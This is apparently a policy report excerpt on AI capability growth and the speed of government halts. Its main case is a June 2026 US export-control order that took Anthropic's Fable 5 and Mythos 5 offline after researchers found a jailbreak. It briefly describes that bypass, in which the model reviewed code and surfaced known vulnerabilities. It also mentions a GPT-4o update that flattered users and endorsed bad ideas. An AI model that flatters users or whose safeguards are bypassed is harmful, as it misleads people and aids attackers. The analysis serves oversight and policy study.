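On Epoch's index, the same three lags bring gains of 7, 23 and 70 points. These gains seem far less alarming, though they come from much the same progress. The 23-point gain is a little less than the gap between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra. A lawmaker would probably learn more about 20 months of progress from comparing those two models than from either number.

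The 1.8-month column is a scenario. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled compared with a period that ended in October 2025. The 3.6-month trend already includes some models released since then, so halving its doubling time may count part of the same speed-up twice. The column is most useful for showing how little time self-accelerating growth would leave for making rules. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, even the emergency drilling rule, one of the fastest in the record, would arrive after tenfold growth.

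### Test scores and danger

A horizon 47 times as long doesn't make a model 47 times as dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked at capability and risk in the same models. It found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

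Models are also weaker at work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. If a disaster would require a long plan that depends on judgement, METR's main trend probably overstates how quickly the danger is growing. This weakness may not last, because METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

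The objection is weaker for hacking. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and AI has improved fastest at work where success is easy to check, as it usually is for an attacker. Hacking ability also spreads to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of these for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If a closed model caused a disaster through its hacking ability, people could probably download a model with similar ability within about seven months. A rule that took 20 months would then arrive more than a year too late to limit that ability to a few companies, even if capability had stopped growing on the day of the disaster.

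### Rules that outlast a model

The more direct objection is that eight new flagship models needn't make a rule obsolete. A duty on companies, such as incident reporting under California's SB 53, is the same for the eighth model as for the first.

Even a lasting duty can depend on a measurement that goes out of date or that only the company can make. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies to the company whichever model it is using. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called exceeding two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97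 from one of the private indicators.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The rule had not expired, but for about three months the public had to rely on the company's interpretation of a number close to the threshold while its models were improving unusually fast. A government rule with the same kind of trigger would have the same problem unless officials could see the underlying data.

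Lawmakers can also write a rule to cover models that don't exist yet, for example by naming a level of capability instead of a product, such as a score above 160 on a public index. Such a rule would keep covering the frontier, but it would soon cover many other models too. If scores keep rising by 14 points a year, a score that only the best models reach today could be ordinary within a year or two, and small companies could become subject to rules meant for a handful of large ones. Lawmakers could let the threshold rise with the frontier, but then a model dangerous enough to need controls today would later fall outside the rule without becoming any safer.

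A rule that covered only the top model would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic depending on which index the drafters picked. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index and its mathematics version, but in September it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Covering every model within a few points of the top would avoid this problem and allow for the uncertainty in each score.

The test a rule requires is the part most likely to go out of date. METR released a new set of tasks in January 2026, partly to measure stronger models. By 8 May it was warning that the set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it published longer tasks. A statute that named the January test would have needed fixing in about three months, faster than any legislature in the historical record acted. The AI Kill Switch Act's yearly review of its definitions would also be too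 slow, because horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Lawmakers could instead require developers to use the best available test and let an agency decide which one that is. The agency could then change the test without a new law, provided it had staff who could tell when the old one had stopped working.

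## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

If capability can grow many times over while officials write a rule, it matters a great deal whether they can take a dangerous model off the market in the meantime. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government took two models off the market in a single evening. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by about 10 pm customers worldwide had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

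The June 2026 order is the best evidence so far that a halt can take effect almost immediately. But it is a single case, and an unusual one because the government used an export law to shut down a product people use over the internet.

### From launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable soon after its launch and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the government found out almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

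Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that the government phoned at 1 pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, and Anthropic removed them only after the government's letter arrived.

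| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and set a 90-minute deadline |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
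| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The models went offline less than five hours after the letter, about a day after Jassy's warning, and three days after the launch. The one-day figure is probably the fairest measure of time to halt, since the government was responding to the warning. Nobody is known to have been harmed, so the halt came before any disaster.

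But the quick decision in June followed weeks of growing distrust. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had earlier given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China. A government with no earlier worries about a model might take longer to act.

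The role of chance is also easy to exaggerate. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials about Fable on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Word would probably have reached the government without Jassy's call.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence from that moment. The process has four steps:

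1. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power to run a public set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. Some of those rules require a licence when an export might serve a dangerous purpose, such as developing weapons of mass destruction or helping a hostile country's military intelligence.
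3. BIS writes privately to one company to inform it that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence under one of these rules.
4. The requirement applies immediately. The company can apply for a licence or stop the transactions, and it risks civil and criminal penalties if it does neither.

BIS doesn't have to publish a draft and wait for comments, because the letter only applies an existing public rule to a named company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That makes them a stopgap, much like the FAA's emergency order on the 737 MAX.

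BIS also skipped the review that licence applications get from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Skipping the review saves time, but it also means fewer people can catch a mistake.

### Why Americans lost access too

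The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order the company to switch off either model, and American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both.

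The order became a worldwide shutdown partly because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer working in San Francisco as well as a customer in France, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

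The other reason was that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, and that a cheap privacy service can disguise their location. The order took effect immediately, which left Anthropic no time to build a nationality check, so it cut off everyone.

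Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic's lack of verified nationality records contributed as much to the breadth of the halt as the government's legal power did. A developer that verified nationality could have received the same letter and kept serving Americans. If other companies start verifying nationality, perhaps to avoid a similar shutdown, the next letter of this kind may cut off far fewer users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also raises the possibility that cutting off every user served a political purpose for Anthropic.

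### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made most of the government's public case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. In this account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Kessler later told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

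Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do that too.

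Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. A group of cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue. According to Herrera and Nolan, even Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model.

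Anthropic and the government were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic asked what the bypass gave an attacker that other models didn't, and found almost nothing. The government seems to have been more worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is Fable with fewer safeguards, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. If the model is the main concern, even a harmless bypass is alarming because it suggests that someone might find a harmful one.

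That worry is reasonable but hard to turn into a standard. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and it thinks no developer can currently prevent them all. The company argued that if any bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. A workable rule would have to separate serious bypasses from trivial ones, and Anthropic acknowledged after the dispute that the industry had no agreed way to do this.

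The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what this bypass could do. It doesn't show how likely a worse one was, and the government's own tests, which might help, are known only from officials' brief descriptions. The order therefore can't count as a success at preventing harm. It may have been a false alarm that kept the public from using the model for nearly three weeks, including people who wanted to use it to defend their own systems.

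The FAA also acted on a possibility when it grounded the 737 MAX, but only after two fatal crashes, and its published order described the evidence. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. The government was able to act quickly partly because it didn't have to give any, so the case doesn't show how quickly it could act if it had to present its evidence first.

### Whether the order was legal

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June. Bloomberg did not publish the letter until the next day, so Rozenshtein could only infer which powers it used. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay based on the published text, is more sceptical.

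The letter cited two powers. The first is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second is a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Harvard essay finds the first an odd choice for an order that covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the order was meant to prevent.

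A harder question is whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- The model's weights, its numerical parameters, are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when customers use it, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign staff.
- The model's answers might qualify if they contain information needed to develop or use something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking every foreign user.
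- Access to the running model is what the order appeared to cover, and it is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use remotely. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't reach that far.

The Harvard essay adds an argument from BIS's own rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

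The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies copy its models this way. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national that program as a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving someone access to a model a release.

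Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech.

The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, dated 18 June, from two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress. They included Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced rival shutdown bills the following month. The members asked 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler said in July that these letters need no interagency review, which may be right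 for ordinary ones. But if the emerging-technology section does require that process, the government was fast partly because it skipped a legally required step.

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, though no court had ordered it to, so the order was never tested in lengthy litigation.

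A separate dispute gives some idea of how a court challenge to the June order might go. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal judge struck down the label on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling shows that courts don't always defer when the government invokes national security, but its legal basis was different, so it doesn't show that the June order was unlawful.

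The Pentagon's label lasted about six months before the judge struck it down, while a judge blocked the 2010 suspension of deepwater drilling in under four weeks. Even a legally weak halt can therefore last for some time. That may be enough if the danger will pass within days or a company can fix it quickly, but a model that stays dangerous for years would need an order that can withstand a court challenge.

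### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days of the order, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved everything. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged the first fixes inadequate and asked for more.

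Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were weak enough to justify an emergency shutdown, but it is Anthropic's description of the government's view.

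Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed blocked for four more days. This sequence makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using a model, because it could check a list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of members of the public.

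On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls in the June letter "are withdrawn", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. It also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and computing power to test them.

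Within 18 days the order had produced a new safeguard and a set of promises about future models. Boeing took 20 months to get the 737 MAX back in the air, though Anthropic had a much smaller fix to make. The speed is impressive, but the promises apply to one company, and a later administration or a new chief executive may see them differently. The settlement also left other developers without a clear standard. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the controls if circumstances changed, without saying which changes would matter.

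### Would it work on another company?

The halt came within five hours because Anthropic obeyed an order it called disproportionate. The company had good reasons to avoid open defiance, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars and, as Bove notes, relied heavily on federal contracts. Officials had achieved much less by asking over the phone earlier that day. A company that also ignored the letter would have faced prosecution or fines, but these take far longer than an evening, and the model could have stayed online in the meantime.

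It's also unclear whether the government would do this to every developer. It sent no similar letter to OpenAI, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done. Officials said only Mythos had crossed the threshold, and if that was the real reason, any company that built an equally capable model could expect the same treatment. But the Trump administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. If hostility contributed, the case is poor evidence of how the government would treat a company it liked.

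OpenAI's experience is slight evidence that officials would put pressure on other companies. Axios reported that its next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold at the start of July while the company held daily technical talks with the government. One person familiar with the June order called it a "de-facto licensing regime" that would make companies unwilling to cross the White House. Kessler made a similar point to Congress, saying that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they skip the voluntary reviews in President Trump's June executive order. The executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, as the R Street Institute points out, so the government was using the threat of BIS restrictions to get companies to take part in voluntary reviews.

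A letter like this has limited reach, even when a government is willing to act. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce what Fable had done in Amazon's report. The order did not restrict Kimi or any other model that people could already download. It also left Anthropic's American employees free to use Fable and Mythos inside the company.

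### Anthropic's case for a statute

Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the order that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had similarly argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

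Anthropic had just lost its best product without warning, so it had an obvious interest in a predictable process, but people with no stake in the company reached similar conclusions. Rozenshtein wrote that Congress would have to set meaningful standards if the government was going to switch frontier models on and off. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might be left with only private orders to individual companies. Kessler was less keen, and told the House committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

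A statutory process could be slower. An outside assessment could easily take weeks if it began only after someone raised an alarm. It could be much quicker if the assessors already had the model, as they would under the early access Anthropic has promised the government. Congress could also let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act would.

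## Other halts of AI systems and what a halt does not reach

Officials have stopped or held back AI products several other times, usually within days or weeks. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak in 2023, and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, two days after sending its first questions. But these halts mostly cut off customers and did little about copies people had already downloaded, use inside the company, or rival products.

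The table compares four official interventions with one withdrawal that a developer chose to make.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Time to halt | Time until service resumed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | EU data protection law | 10 days | 29 days | Privacy notice, opt-out from training, age question |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Regulator's questions, 28 January 2025 | EU data protection law | 2 days | Ban still in force in March 2026 | App left Italian stores, but the website kept working |
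| Cruise robotaxis in California | Crash, 2 October 2023 | State permit rules for self-driving cars | 22 days | Driverless service never returned | Owner later gave up the business |
| GPT-5.6 in the US | Officials' worries about its hacking ability, June 2026 | None (a request) | Before public release | 13 days from limited to general release | Extra government testing |
| GPT-4o update | Users' complaints, April 2025 | None (OpenAI's own decision) | 3 days | Older version returned at once | OpenAI dropped the update |

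### Two orders from Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that they might also have seen names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March its president used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's board ratified the order nine days later.

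The order applied as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The order didn't tell OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, just as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic three years later didn't mention a shutdown. Sam Altman said OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

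On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by 30 April and two more later. On 28 April it reported that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT was back in Italy that day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). People could now object to OpenAI's use of their data for training, and new users had to give a date of birth.

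This fell somewhat short of what the authority had asked for. It wanted people to be able to correct false statements ChatGPT made about them, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching correction, and offered a form and an email address. The authority also seems to have had less leverage once the service was back. In May it complained that OpenAI had begun a required public information campaign without first agreeing on the contents with it.

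The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after ordering the halt, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine had been the only final decision by any European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch period, but still credits the temporary ban with real changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

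DeepSeek was less cooperative. The Garante sent its questions on 28 January 2025, and the two companies behind the chatbot answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that EU data protection law didn't apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the authority ordered them, with no end date, to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It found the same day that existing users could still log in through the website.

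Longo writes in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already installed the app could also keep using it. The order threatened fines and criminal penalties, which matter less to a company with little to lose in Italy. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, whereas DeepSeek denied having sought any. The two days therefore measure how fast the regulator could issue an order, which did not fully stop the service.

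### Robotaxis, a request and a voluntary withdrawal

California's halt of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, took longer. A crash in San Francisco seriously injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that one reason the department gave was Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision. Officials might have acted sooner if they had known everything from the start.

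California's rules already allowed the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to suspend a permit immediately when a vehicle posed an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could carry passengers without a driver again. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and the driverless service never resumed.

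The US government had no such permit to suspend in June 2026, when two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. They had already seen a preview of its capabilities. OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July.

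Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (*Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the law, since President Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But officials made the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect serious consequences if it refused.

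The request is weaker evidence of government power than it looks, because OpenAI released the model when Altman had hoped to from the beginning, a couple of weeks after the preview. OpenAI accepted a short delay, during which Commerce Department staff ran more tests and the company kept experts in Washington to answer questions. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have accepted a three-month delay.

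Developers also withdraw models without government pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began restoring the previous version three days after releasing the update. The removal of DeepSeek's Italian app is harder to call voluntary, because DeepSeek reported removing it only a day after the regulator's letter.

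### Grok: blocks in days, a ban in months

In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make explicit images of women and children without consent. After a global backlash, xAI limited image generation to paying users, which critics thought did not fully address the problem (The Nightly, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia block Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok*). Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok. Indonesia blocked it temporarily on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the same weekend (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

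The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, took much longer:

| Date | Step | Days since Indonesia's block |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | 52 days before |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement that includes the ban | 117 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment enters into force | 198 |
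| 2 December 2026 | Ban begins to apply | 326 |

The scandal probably prompted the ban, though not the bill itself, which the Commission had proposed about seven weeks before the blocks. Members of the European Parliament added the ban by amendment, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) says that the agreement followed the outrage over Grok. The timing fits, but members might have proposed a ban even without the scandal. As with the American drug law of 1938, legislators could add a new rule quickly because a bill was already pending.

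The ban also covers AI systems built to make such images, and systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent the images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). It can therefore apply to any company's general chatbot if the safeguards are poor, which a national block can't do. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks covered one product in two countries, but they came almost 11 months earlier.

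### Why the halts were quick

Officials in Italy and California used existing powers, so they didn't have to wait for a legislature. They also didn't have to finish an investigation first. The Garante acted against ChatGPT because its data processing might be unlawful, much as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes might have had the same cause.

The other advantage was that ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls, so the company could block a whole country without changing anything on users' devices. The DeepSeek case shows that this depends on the company's cooperation. DeepSeek's app probably kept working on phones in Italy because the company's servers kept responding to it. If a foreign company won't cooperate, the government has to do the blocking itself, as Indonesia and Malaysia did.

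When a regulator relies on an existing power, the remedy tends to fit the old law instead of the new danger. Italy used a privacy law and got better privacy notices. If ChatGPT had been helping people build weapons, the seven conditions would have done nothing about it. California's rules were a better match because they directly covered whether the cars were safe.

### Copies already downloaded

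The DeepSeek order also shows how little a halt can do about open-weight models. Anyone may freely use and modify DeepSeek's model and code, as datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* points out. The Garante's order bound two companies in China, so it did not apply to an Italian business running its own copy of the model.

For privacy this mattered less than it seems, because a business that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send its conversations to China. It matters more for a model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking, since a downloaded copy is just as capable and the person running it can remove the safeguards.

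A halt could still reach many users of open models, because most people can't run the strongest ones at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 with the full weights to follow, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Iacono. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering it. Such an order would cut casual misuse considerably, but it would do much less against a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines. People could also still run smaller models on modest hardware.

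### Use and training inside the company

While officials were deciding which customers could have GPT-5.6, OpenAI's own staff were already using it heavily. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that during internal testing the average researcher generated more than twice as much text a day with the new model as at the busiest point with GPT-5.5. It also describes GPT-5.6 as the company's strongest model yet for speeding up AI research. Keeping a model from customers does almost nothing to reduce the risk that it helps build a more dangerous successor.

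A halt can sometimes restrict a company's internal use of its own models. In late June, some of Anthropic's employees still could not use its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The export control that blocked them depended on their nationality, not on what they were doing with the models. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly cover internal use, but it hasn't passed.

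Training can also continue during a halt. California let Cruise keep developing its cars with a safety driver on board, which was sensible because the driver could take over. An AI developer under a deployment halt could move the chips that had been serving customers to training its next model. The halt might then make that model arrive sooner, although the lost revenue would tend to delay it.

Regulators have interrupted training before. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and by September X had agreed to stop using them permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum article cites both cases to argue that regulators can change how AI companies operate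 without fining them.

The two cases are encouraging evidence that a halt can happen quickly, since the one that went to court took about a month. But both concerned particular data, so Meta and xAI could keep training on everything else. Neither case tested whether a regulator could stop a training run because of what the finished model might be able to do. Officials would also find it harder to check compliance with such an order, because outsiders can see when a chatbot goes offline but not what a company's data centre is computing.

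### Rival models

Halting one company's model leaves its competitors free to offer something similar. Two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model rivalled Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Mythos 5 still scored higher in OpenAI's July results, at 78% to GPT-5.6's 73.5%, but the gap is small enough that anyone who thought Mythos was too dangerous to sell would have reason to worry about GPT-5.6 too.

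The request to OpenAI is the best reply to this objection. Officials noticed that OpenAI was about to release a comparable model and went to it too. This approach can work for a while because there are so few developers at the frontier. It becomes harder as more companies catch up, especially foreign ones, because officials must negotiate with each one separately unless one rule covers them all. The EU's nudification ban took nearly a year partly because it was a rule for all companies.

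OpenAI makes a related argument against restricting access at all. It says that too much blocking stops defenders from testing and repairing their systems while attackers keep using other models, including open-source ones. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable when a rival model is nearly as good. It is weaker when one model is far ahead, because attackers who switch to other models lose significant capability.

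### People who rely on the model

A halt does more harm when more people depend on the model, and officials may be less willing to order one. Legion LegalTech sued the government within 11 days of losing access to Claude Fable 5, and a hospital or power company in the same position would have a stronger complaint.

Users can often fall back on an older model. OpenAI moved everyone back to an earlier version when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could already send requests that triggered Fable's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8. A fallback makes a halt much less disruptive if the danger comes from the newest model's extra ability. It fails if the old model has the same flaw, or if users' work now depends on the new one.

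The existing cases probably make halts look easier than they will be. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy acted, so few businesses there can have depended on it. San Francisco had plenty of other taxis, and GPT-5.6 had no public users. No government has yet switched off a model that large parts of an economy had relied on for years, and a government could easily hesitate for longer than the halt itself would take.

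### Knowing that there is a danger

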